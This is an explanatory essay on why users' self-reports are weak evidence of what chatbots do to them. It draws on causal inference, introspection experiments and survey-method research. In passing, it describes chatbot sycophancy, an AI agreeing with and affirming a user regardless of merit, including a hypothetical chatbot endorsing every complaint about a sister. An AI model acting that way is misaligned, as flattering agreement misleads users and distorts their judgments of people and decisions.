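# Why users' self-reports are weak evidence of a chatbot's psychological effects

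## What would show that a chatbot changed someone?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and keep some users company. Researchers, journalists and the firms that build chatbots want to know how this affects people's mood, habits and decisions, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the users. They might ask whether the chatbot has made users happier, whether users have come to depend on it, or whether they decide better with it. The answers are *self-reports*, meaning anything a person tells a researcher about her own feelings, behaviour, opinions or reasons. Psychology depends on self-reports because nobody else can feel what a person feels. But to say what a chatbot did to her, she has to identify a cause as well as describe a feeling, and identifying the cause is much harder.

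Ruth, an invented user, talks to a chatbot every evening. One Tuesday she rates her mood on a scale from 0 to 10, giving it a 5 just before she starts and a 7 an hour later. When a researcher asks her about the difference, she says the chatbot helps.

She may be right. Other things could have produced the same two numbers:

1. The day ended. By the second rating, work was an hour further behind her.
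2. She sat down and rested. A book might have done as much.
3. Her mood was going to recover anyway. If Ruth tends to open the chatbot when she feels worse than usual, her next rating will tend to be higher whatever she does in between, because she started from an unusually low point. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is easy to miss, since from the inside it looks exactly like help.
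4. A friend texted while she was typing. Something usually happens in an hour.

Ruth could be honest and attentive and still have no way to tell these apart.

### State reports and causal reports

A *state report* is a self-report of how things are now, such as "My mood is a 7." A *causal report* is a self-report of what produced a state or a choice, such as "The chatbot helps." People combine the two in everyday speech. When Ruth says "The chatbot made me less lonely," she is reporting how lonely she is today, remembering how lonely she used to be, and explaining what made the difference. Her explanation can be wrong even if she is right about how lonely she is.

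Reports of a current state can also be wrong. Ruth might round up her mood rating or put on a brave face, but she can at least observe the mood she is rating. To say what caused it, she needs to know how she would have felt that evening without the chatbot. Psychologists have experimental evidence that people often misjudge what influenced them, but even a person with perfect insight into her own mind would lack this comparison.

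Asking other people about a chatbot's effects on users doesn't solve the problem with self-reports. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that more Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social and mental health support, with differences by age and race. This is a finding about public opinion, and most respondents have never met any given user, who at least knows how she feels.

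### What an effect is

The *effect* of the chatbot on Ruth is the difference between how she is after using it and how the same Ruth would have been, at the same moment, without it. Write Y for the outcome, here her mood at the end of the evening. Y(1) is the outcome with the chatbot and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The effect is then

Y(1) − Y(0)

On that Tuesday Y(1) is 7. Y(0) is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened under the alternative that did not occur, and nobody knows its value. If Ruth would have drifted up to 6.5 on her own, the chatbot added half a point. If she would have reached 7, it added nothing. Perhaps she would have phoned her sister and ended the evening at 8, in which case the chatbot left her a point lower. She would still have felt better at the end than at the start, and still have said that it helps.

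The formula does not include Ruth's earlier rating of 5. A before-and-after comparison uses that rating in place of Y(0), which is correct only if her mood would have stayed the same for an hour without the chatbot.

The sister also matters because measuring the chatbot's effect requires specifying what the person would have done without it. The chatbot may do well compared with an hour of staring at the ceiling but badly compared with the phone call, and both comparisons are legitimate.

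Ruth could test the chatbot on herself by flipping a coin every evening for two months, chatting only on heads, and comparing her average ratings for evenings with and without the chatbot. This would give her a fair estimate of its average effect, provided that one night's conversation does not carry over into the next. Just skipping the chatbot on Wednesday would be less reliable, because Wednesday may differ from other days in other ways. Even the coin-flip experiment could not show her the effect on any particular evening. Almost nobody who tells a survey that a chatbot helps has run an experiment like this.

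### Comparing groups

Since nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, researchers compare groups of people. Suppose that chatbot users average 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and non-users average 5. It is tempting to call the extra point the effect. In fact it is a sum:

observed gap = average effect on the users + the gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose a survey finds that chatbot users average 6 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 5. If the users would have averaged 5 without their chatbots, the chatbots caused the whole one-point difference, and if they would have averaged 6, the chatbots caused none of it. If they would have averaged 6.5, the chatbots lowered their loneliness by half a point, even though they are still lonelier than everyone else. The survey data would be the same in all three cases.

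*Confounding* can produce a gap between users and non-users even if the chatbot has no effect. A confounder is something that affects both whether a person uses the chatbot and how she fares. For example, moving to a new city could leave a person with few people to talk to, which makes her lonely and also gives her a reason to talk to the chatbot.

*Random assignment* deals with this by using chance, such as a coin flip, to decide who gets which treatment. Having just moved house doesn't affect which group someone lands in, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and the gap that would have existed anyway averages out to zero. The people who get no treatment, or a minimal version of it, form the *control group*. Their outcomes stand in for the Y(0) that nobody can see in the treated people.

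Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran an experiment of this sort with 625 active ChatGPT users. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or, in the control group, for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness relative to the control group, with an estimated difference of −0.10 (p = 0.03). If the longer break had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Two weeks after participants had gone back to AI, the estimated difference was −0.16 (p = 0.02). People on the longer break also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising.

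The 95% *confidence interval* for the −0.10 estimate, calculated from the estimate and its p-value, is roughly −0.19 to −0.01. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of intervals constructed this way would contain the true value. The data are therefore consistent with a real reduction in loneliness, but also with one close to zero. The later estimate, −0.16, has an interval of roughly −0.30 to −0.02. The two intervals overlap so much that the apparent growth in the effect from 0.10 to 0.16 could easily be noise.

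The experiment is also narrower than its headline might suggest. It compares a long break from AI with a short one. The participants mostly used AI for practical tasks (84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use), unlike Ruth in her evening talks. All of them knew how long they had gone without it, which can influence answers to a questionnaire.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express a difference in *standard deviation (SD) units*, which measure it relative to how much people's scores vary. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 0.4 points is 0.2 SD units, which by convention counts as small. A small average effect can still matter when many people use the product, and it can hide large effects on a few of them.

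Confidence intervals account only for *random error*, the scatter in no particular direction that comes from who happened to be in the sample and from a user tapping 7 when she might as well have tapped 6. Random error shrinks as the sample grows. *Systematic error*, which includes confounding, pushes the results in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

The way a survey is conducted probably also affects the answers. *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares three international surveys across the 23 countries they have in common. One uses face-to-face and telephone interviews, one uses the web, and one uses both telephone and web. The web answers give the clearest evidence that wellbeing rises with age. People may disclose things online that they would not tell an interviewer, or web surveys may reach a different sort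 of young person. Doubling the number of respondents would not show which explanation is right.

### What Ruth could know about mood, dependence and judgment

Claims about what chatbots do to people mostly concern one of these outcomes, and Ruth is not equally well placed on all of them.

A user is the best authority on whether she feels low or lonely tonight, but she does not know whether she would feel lonelier without the chatbot. The deactivation experiment suggests how easily she could miss such an effect. Participants wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If that is how the break reduced loneliness, then ordinary use had kept them lonelier by replacing conversations, and they could not have reported this from memory because those conversations never happened.

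*Dependence* means continuing to want or need the chatbot out of proportion to the benefit it brings. Ruth can report that she wants it and roughly how often she gives in. But to judge whether her wanting is out of proportion, she has to know the benefit, which is again an effect, Y(1) − Y(0).

Surveys often try to measure dependence by asking people to imagine life without the chatbot. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey of 1,000 people who had used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, some of whom said they would be unhappy to lose them. That answer is a prediction, and someone who has not gone a week without the chatbot has little to base it on. Even an accurate prediction would not establish dependence, since people also miss things that are good for them.

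Ruth knows what she believes, how sure she is and what she decided, but not what she would have decided without the chatbot. Her rating of her mood more or less *is* the measurement of Y(1), but when the outcome is the quality of a decision, she can observe even Y(1) only partly, because whether she chose well depends on facts outside her head. Her confidence is a poor substitute for those facts, particularly if the chatbot is prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with and affirm a user whether or not this is warranted. After talking to such a chatbot, she may truthfully report that she feels surer, even though she is right no more often than before.

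### Lonelier young people and their AI friends

In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, says the survey ran from May 28 to August 21 and included 15,925 people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, gives the sample as more than 16,000. A third of respondents said they had used AI as a companion, and 68% said they had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

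Gault quotes the researchers, who decline to choose between three explanations: loneliness may lead young people to use AI, AI companionship may change their social lives, or other circumstances may explain both. The survey contains some material on each.

Loneliness plausibly leads to AI use, since six in ten respondents said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and a chatbot is on the same phone. Outside the survey, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some support to the idea that AI use adds to loneliness, though its participants mostly used AI to get work done.

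In the survey, young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and loneliness was more common among those who often communicated with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often communicated with family or in-person friends. A mainly online social life could therefore account for part of the gap without any contribution from the chatbot. Home life could account for another part. Respondents with comfortable finances, a safe home and a strong bond with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on a 10-point scale, than respondents in the opposite situation. If young people from unhappy homes turn to AI friends more often, their loneliness would predate the chatbot.

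Gallup's analysts adjusted the 3.4-point figure for other factors, which amounts to comparing respondents who are alike in the other respects Gallup recorded. This adjustment is worth doing, but it can remove only confounders that the survey asked about and measured well, and it can't rule out that loneliness causes the AI use.

The survey also can't rule out that AI friends reduce loneliness among the young people who have them. These young people could be lonelier than their peers but less lonely than they would otherwise have been, as in the example where users average 6 but would have averaged 6.5. Gault also reports the direction of the gap but not its size, so we can't tell whether it is large enough to worry about under any explanation.

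In the same survey, causal reports and state reports did not match. Respondents who cope with loneliness by scrolling gave a causal report when they rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with people in person. But in respondents' reports of their own state, frequent scrolling of short videos was associated with more loneliness and lower life ratings, while strong in-person friendships were associated with less loneliness. The respondents may still be right that scrolling helps them. Loneliness may lead people to scroll more, and a habit can soothe for ten minutes but do harm over a year. The helpfulness ratings alone, however, would have made scrolling and friendship look about equally good.

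The large sample helps less than it seems to. In a simple random sample of 16,000 people, random error on a share of about one third would be under one percentage point. But Gallup used face-to-face probability samples in only two of the 16 countries. In the other 14 it used nonprobability online samples, in which each person's chance of being selected is unknown. Young people who are easy to recruit online may differ from others in the habits being studied, and differences between countries may partly reflect whether people answered online or to an interviewer.

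Short summaries leave out most of this. On its *Wellbeing* page, Gallup describes the study in one line, writing that offline factors such as safe homes "matter most for wellbeing". Safe homes surely do matter, and there are plenty of other reasons to think so, but the survey found only that they are associated with wellbeing.

The loneliness figure gives a school counsellor who learns that a student treats a chatbot as a friend some reason to ask whether the student is lonely. But the survey can't show whether taking the chatbot away would make that student more or less lonely, because it has no data on Y(0), the student's loneliness without the chatbot.

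## Can people tell what influenced them?

Ruth might object that she doesn't need an experiment to know that the chatbot cheers her up, because she can feel it happening. Someone who trips on a kerb doesn't need a control group to know what tripped her. If people could observe influences on their own minds as directly, their causal reports would be good evidence even though nobody can observe Y(0).

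Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that *introspection*, or looking into one's own mind, rarely reveals causes. They accepted that people know a great deal about their own feelings, plans and focus of attention, but argued that people have little or no access to the process that produces a judgment or a choice. When asked why they did something, people work out a plausible answer from everyday theories about why people do such things, but feel as if they are observing the reason directly.

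When a guest says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that she has asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, thought of a plausible reason, and quickly checked that the people she dislikes most weren't there.

People can fail to notice what influenced them, which psychologists call the *stimulus*. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, participants followed a voice in one ear while tones played in the other. They said they had heard no tones, and they could not tell the tones that had been played from new ones, yet they liked the played ones better.

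People can also fail to notice that their own opinions have changed. Goethals and Reckman grouped high school students who agreed about busing, the policy of transporting children between districts to integrate schools, with a student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite side. Most of the students who had supported busing changed sides. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, warning that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having been against busing all along, and nobody said the discussion had changed their mind.

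Finally, a person can notice both the stimulus and her response without realizing that the stimulus affected the response. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments examined this kind of failure.

### Stockings, cords and a novel

In the best known of these experiments, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, told passers-by that they were running a consumer survey, and asked which pair was the best quality. Of the 52 participants, 12% chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third, and 40% the rightmost, according to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

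If position had no influence, choices this uneven would turn up a little over 1% of the time (calculated from the percentages), so luck is an unlikely explanation. But studies have not consistently found that people prefer the rightmost item. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites a 2006 replication with mixed results and several studies in which people preferred items in the middle. The mixed evidence matters because the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them were wrong only if it had. Even if the effect was real, about 13 of the 52 would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, and those shoppers were right to deny it.

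In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, though the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people didn't think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Maier let them struggle for several minutes, then walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they had got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

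Maier also showed some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before giving them the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint. But some of his participants did better than the usual retelling suggests. Ericsson and Simon (1980) point out in *Verbal Reports as Data* that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it had reached the solution all at once.

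People also report influences that were not there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had added to the emotional impact. This may be the more worrying mistake for research on chatbots, since a user who says "It helped" is also reporting an influence.

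### Do participants know more than outsiders?

If people explain themselves by applying everyday theories, an outsider with the same theories should explain them just as well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts about the applicant: whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee during her interview, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The women rated her and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating.

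Because different women read different versions, the researchers could calculate how much each fact changed the ratings. They also asked separate observers, who never saw the application, to guess how such facts would affect someone's judgment. They compared the answers using *correlations*, which range from 1 (a perfect match in pattern) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (a perfect reversal).

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
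|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likability | −.31 | .89 |

Participants were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were slightly more accurate (.98). It is common knowledge that academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgments, participants' explanations were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could have said.

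Each of these correlations compares only five facts, so a value such as −.31 could easily be noise. They also use averages across participants, which can hide what individuals knew about themselves. In 1978 Smith and Miller reanalysed the study and found what they considered clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, asked people to explain choices they had not made, instead of trying to work out the true cause of a choice. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes asked why. In some of those cases, they used a card trick to swap the photographs, so that participants explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected.

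Most people didn't notice the swaps. In the researchers' original 2005 experiment, participants detected no more than 26% of them. In a later experiment, 80 participants each judged 15 pairs, with four seconds for each choice and three swaps. They detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure *choice blindness*.

The participants who missed a swap gave reasons as readily as they did for their real choices. One looked at the face she had rejected and said, "Well it is the eyes, I like big eyes". Others praised a nose or said the woman reminded them of a friend. In the 2005 experiment, independent raters found these explanations no less emotional, specific or confident than explanations of real choices. A computer analysis of the wording in the later experiment also found very few differences between the two.

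People can't remember their reasons for a choice they didn't make, so these participants must have made up at least part of their answers on the spot. The experiment doesn't show that people also invent their reasons for real choices. Someone looking at a photograph can always find something to like in it, and people may remember little from comparing strangers' faces for four seconds. But the experiment does show that a fluent, detailed and sincere explanation can be wrong, and interviewers usually have little else to judge by.

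### What the critics say

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so we can't use their experiments to estimate how often people misjudge causes in ordinary life. The researchers were often wrong themselves, since most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the results could reflect *demand effects*, which occur when participants change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers expect. A student asked how the crib passage affected her might assume that it must have had some effect. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that this was possible, and that the shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking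 silly.

Smith and Miller's more basic objection was that no result could refute the theory as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it. Nisbett and Wilson could take a participant's wrong explanation as a sign that she lacked access to the cause, and attribute a correct one to an everyday theory that happened to be right. Comparing participants with observers makes the theory refutable, but only if researchers agree on what the observers should know. Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have access to their mental processes instead of whether they have it.

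In 1980, the psychologist Peter White claimed to have refuted Nisbett and Wilson with evidence that people explain themselves more accurately when they remember more of what went through their minds. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reports that neither a reanalysis of White's data nor a redesigned experiment with 51 undergraduates found this pattern. These results remove one piece of evidence against Nisbett and Wilson but add none for them, and the new experiment was small. White later concluded that their proposal was "at present untestable" (quoted by Johansson and colleagues), because nobody could say what introspective access consists of or how it should affect accuracy.

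Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and choosing a pair without being able to say what caused her to prefer it, and this would not be a failure of introspection. In their 2014 review *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Newell and Shanks similarly argue that position may matter only because it determines the order in which a shopper looks at the stockings. If so, "I compared the quality" could correctly describe how she decided.

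This defence of introspection seems reasonable, but it doesn't support self-reports about chatbots. It treats the shopper as an authority on how she decided, but accepts that she may not know what influenced her choice. To answer a survey question about whether a chatbot made them happier, users need to know what influenced them.

### When people do know

Ericsson and Simon proposed that people can accurately report what they were paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory, where it may last only seconds. Researchers should therefore ask immediately what the person was thinking on a particular occasion. In one experiment of this sort, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

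Self-reports are less accurate when people have to summarise many occasions or describe something they have done so often that it has become automatic. People then fill the gaps by inference, which is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson said they always do.

Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that in many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, each participant saw only one version of the situation. The researchers wanted her to explain why she had behaved differently from people who saw another version, but she couldn't have remembered the answer because she had never made the comparison. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, turned this criticism into what reads like a mock recipe for proving that people lack self-insight: give different groups different treatments, deceive them, and ask them to identify what varied.

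It is a good objection to the experiments as tests of introspection, but Ruth, like the participants, can't observe Y(0).

The best recent evidence that people do understand their choices is *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 participants. In the studies of homes, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent, using a table that described each home by nine features such as size and kitchen quality. Afterwards they said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with estimates, based on the choices, of how much each feature had actually mattered.

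The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes and .86 in another. In a similar study of films it was .57. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was only .44. About half of the participants in the homes studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants only lowered the averages to .75 and .82.

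Morris and colleagues also paid observers to study a participant's choices and guess how much each feature had mattered to her. The participants' own reports were more accurate, with average correlations .17 higher for homes and .25 higher for films. The participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, even though these observers knew far more than those in the 1977 study. Participants may have relied on what they already knew about their tastes, such as a dislike of small homes, rather than on introspection. The researchers doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

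These results are a reason to doubt that people know little about what influences them. But the task had a table that listed everything participants were supposed to consider, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The studies didn't test influences that participants were unlikely to notice, such as a subtle visual cue. Ruth could probably tell a researcher that she chose her chatbot because it was free and quick, but these studies don't show whether she could tell if its tone had changed her opinion of her sister.

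### Other people are easier to influence

People believe in hidden influences, but mostly on others. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross asked people how prone they and others were to various biases. Respondents tended to rate themselves as less biased than the average American, and even than their fellow students, a tendency known as the *bias blind spot*. When the researchers described a bias that might have just affected respondents' ratings of themselves, most insisted that those ratings were accurate. Pronin and colleagues suggest that the blind spot arises partly because people judge others by their behavior but check themselves for bias by introspection, find no trace of it, and take that as evidence that they are unbiased.

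Media researchers have found a similar pattern called the *third-person effect*, in which people tend to think that messages influence others more than themselves. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Sun, Pan and Shen estimated the average gap at about 0.65 standard deviations, which is substantial.

The gap could arise because respondents underestimate the influence on themselves, overestimate the influence on everyone else, or both. Any individual may be right to think she is hard to persuade, but a representative sample can't be less easily influenced, on average, than the public it represents. A habit of seeing others as more easily influenced than oneself could also have contributed to the Pew finding that Americans more often think chatbots hurt lonely users than help them.

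Embarrassment could also distort what users say about themselves, and not always in the same direction. A person may readily say that a chatbot helped her but deny that it swayed her, because being swayed is more embarrassing than being helped.

### What this means for a chatbot user

The part of Nisbett and Wilson's argument that has held up is narrower than their title suggests. People often know what they were deliberately weighing. But when they say what produced a feeling or an opinion, they are inferring the cause from a theory that may happen to be right. Nisbett and Wilson expected it to be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and there is no other plausible explanation.

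None of the experiments above involved a chatbot, so applying them to Ruth is an inference. Suppose the chatbot tells her that the last train leaves at 11:10, and she leaves the party early to catch it. She noticed the message, it gave her an obvious reason to leave, and she had been enjoying the party. If she says she left because of the chatbot, she is almost certainly right. She is probably also right if she says a particular reply made her laugh.

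Her broader claims are less likely to be right. When an influence builds up over months of evening conversations, there is no particular moment at which she would notice it, and by the time a researcher asks, she will have forgotten most of the conversations. If her opinions have changed, she may believe she always held her current views, as the students who discussed busing did.

People can also easily overlook a chatbot's agreeable tone. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to miss the setting in which they encounter an object, because a question about the object draws attention to the object itself. If Ruth comes to think that her sister treats her unfairly and is asked why, she will probably talk about what her sister did. She is less likely to mention that the chatbot agreed with her every time she complained, since its agreement may have felt like confirmation that she was right.

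Phone calls that the chatbot has replaced are even harder to notice. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would rarely name the absence of something as a cause, so a user who is lonelier without those calls may blame her job or the winter instead.

She also has ready-made theories: talking about problems helps, and too much screen time is bad for you. Either could be true of her, but she could have given either answer before she first used the chatbot. A researcher could check this by asking people who don't use chatbots to guess what users like Ruth will say about the effects. If their guesses match the users' answers, the answers may still be correct, but there is little reason to think the users learned them from experience.

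## What goes wrong when a survey asks people how they have changed?

A researcher who wants to know how the chatbot affected Ruth can ask her, "Has the chatbot made you more lonely or less lonely?" This is a *change question*, which asks people directly whether something has changed them and in which direction. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) documented nearly 200 change questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. Chatbot researchers use them too. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compares chat with other ways of persuading people about recycling or public transit, participants reported afterwards whether the topic had become more important to them, less important, or neither.

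To answer the question about loneliness, Ruth has to compare Y(1) with her best guess at Y(0). She reports only the direction of the difference, so even an accurate answer would leave out its size. And many people don't seem to make the comparison at all.

In November 2017 a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely", and evangelical Christians gave that answer more often than "less likely". These voters may have supported Moore regardless of the allegations and had no other way to say so.

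This is *response substitution*, in which people answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. A diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service as terrible if nobody asks her about the food. When people are asked how their attitude has changed, they report its *level* (how much they support Moore) instead. Likewise, a chatbot user who is rarely lonely might choose "less lonely" even if she was no lonelier before she started using it.

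### The accusation against Tony Cornish

Graham and Coppock tested this explanation with several little-known politicians. One was Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. A Democratic colleague had accused him of making inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied. Few people elsewhere had heard of him, so the researchers could control who knew about the accusation.

One random group of respondents read a short profile of Cornish that included the accusation, then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. In another group, chance decided whether each person read the same profile or a version without the accusation. Everyone in this group rated their likelihood of supporting him from 1 (nearly zero) to 7 (nearly certain). Because of the random assignment, the difference between the two versions' average ratings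 estimates the accusation's effect.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Said "no change" | 11% | 57% |
| Said "more likely" | 2% | 19% |
| Effect in the experiment (7-point scale) | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the change question suggested that the accusation hurt Cornish badly among Democrats and hardly at all among Republicans. The experiment found nearly the opposite. On average, Democrats rated him 2.66 without the accusation and 2.68 with it, while Republicans rated him 5.32 without it and 3.31 with it (Graham and Coppock, *Supplementary materials for Asking About Attitude Change*, 2020). In answering the change question, most Democrats seem to have been saying that they didn't want him in office.

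Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the change question, and only 103 Democrats and 73 Republicans were in the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the Democrats' estimate of 0.02 is −0.61 to 0.65, so their support may have dropped by as much as half a point. If nearly all of them had become slightly less supportive, most of the 87% would have been telling the truth.

The Republicans' answers are harder to defend. Even if the 24% who said "less likely" had all dropped from 7 to 1, the average would have fallen by less than 1.5 points, but it actually fell by 2.

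### Asking for the level first

If people use change questions to express their level of support, letting them express it first should make their answers more accurate. Graham and Coppock asked another random group to rate their support for Cornish just before the change question. The share answering "less likely" fell from 87% to 63% among Democrats and rose from 24% to 38% among Republicans. Both parties' answers moved towards the experimental result.

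Cornish was one of 11 cases in the study. Others included a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law and a graph of murder rates in states with and without the death penalty. The researchers tried the level question on nine of the cases, and it reduced the share of people reporting any change by 10 percentage points. The reduction was 13.5 points among Democrats, about 8 among Republicans and about 2 among independents. The estimate for independents is very imprecise, but a smaller reduction would make sense if they had less partisan feeling to express. The *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* attributes the article's figure of 14 for Democrats to a rounding error.

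The tax law produced one of the largest shifts. Among Republicans asked right away how the list of provisions had changed their support for the law, 70% said it made them more supportive, compared with 30% of those who had first said how much they supported the law. The experiment found no clear effect of the list on either party.

The researchers had a randomised benchmark for ten of the 11 cases, which gave them 20 comparisons, one for each party in each case. In 12 of the 20, the change question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment. Guessing at random would have been wrong about ten times. The exact count doesn't mean much, because some of the experimental effects were so close to zero that their direction is uncertain, but a useful measure should have done better than this.

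### The counterfactual format

Graham and Coppock recommend replacing the change question with two level questions. Respondents first say what they think now, and then how they would have answered if they had not known the information. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first. If Ỹ(0) stands for a person's guess at her own Y(0), the result is

Y(1) − Ỹ(0)

which equals the real effect only if the guess is correct. The researchers call this the *counterfactual format*.

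It should reduce response substitution because people can express their support or dislike in their first answer instead of through their report of change. It also splits one hard task into two easier ones, and gives the size of the change as well as its direction. It got the direction wrong in only three of the 20 comparisons.

To test the guesses, the researchers also asked everyone in the experiment to imagine being in the other group. In the Cornish case, the resulting estimates were −0.49 for Democrats and −1.07 for Republicans, while the experimental effects were 0.02 and −2.01. The estimates now correctly showed that Republicans had moved more, but captured only about half of their shift. Republicans who had read the accusation guessed that they would otherwise have rated Cornish 4.48, but those who hadn't read it rated him 5.32.

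Democrats reported a fall that the experiment did not detect. The article originally said that whenever the counterfactual format got the direction of an effect wrong, its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The errata correct this, since the interval around the Democrats' estimate of −0.49 runs from −0.71 to −0.27, which excludes zero. The experimental estimate is too imprecise to prove the Democrats wrong, but on average they reported a clear fall for which there is no good evidence.

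The counterfactual and experimental estimates differed significantly in six of the 20 comparisons. Many of the groups were too small to reveal moderate errors, so the guesses in the other 14 may also have been wrong. Graham and Coppock treat the format as a measure of what people *believe* about an effect.

### How well do the guesses hold up?

Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, randomly assigned 5,011 Americans to one format or the other after Donald Trump's indictment over classified documents. When asked directly about change, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him and 16% said less likely. Those given the counterfactual format put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average, and guessed that it would have been 65.7% without the indictment. The direct question therefore suggested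 that the indictment had helped him, while the counterfactual format did not. Among people who planned to vote in neither party's primary, and so had less reason to take a side, similar shares reported a change in both formats.

This fits response substitution, but almost everyone had already heard about the indictment, so there was no experimental benchmark to show whether the format with fewer reports of change was more accurate. Barari and colleagues also point out that people may anchor their second answer on the first, or repeat it because they aren't paying attention. Either would make effects look smaller than they are.

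Trump's criminal conviction in May 2024 provided a tougher test. Walker and three co-authors were already interviewing the same voters every few weeks for *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events* (2026), and the verdict came in the middle of a round. They compared people interviewed just before and just after it and found virtually no effect on Trump's supporters. Yet about 60% of his supporters said the conviction made them much more likely to vote for him.

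The counterfactual questions asked before the verdict also failed. About 10% of supporters had said they would vote for Trump if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. After the conviction, these people abandoned him at no higher rate than similar people interviewed just before it. They had been weaker supporters throughout. Some may have used the hypothetical question to express doubts about Trump, which would again be response substitution. However, these supporters were predicting their reactions, while a user looking back at least knows how she feels now.

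Results outside politics are mixed. In *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (2018), Mueller and Gaus ran 40 small trials of a seven-minute video about organ donation. Viewers' guesses about what they would have known and thought without the video gave accurate estimates of its effect. Jakiela and co-authors found that participants in a Kenyan trial of help for new businesses had accurate beliefs about how the help affected their occupations.

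McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed people who had entered a business competition with prizes averaging $50,000. Winners overestimated how much winning had helped them stay in business and grow. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' opinions of three American employment programmes with estimates of how much the programmes had helped them. The opinions and estimates were essentially unrelated in two programmes and modestly related in the third.

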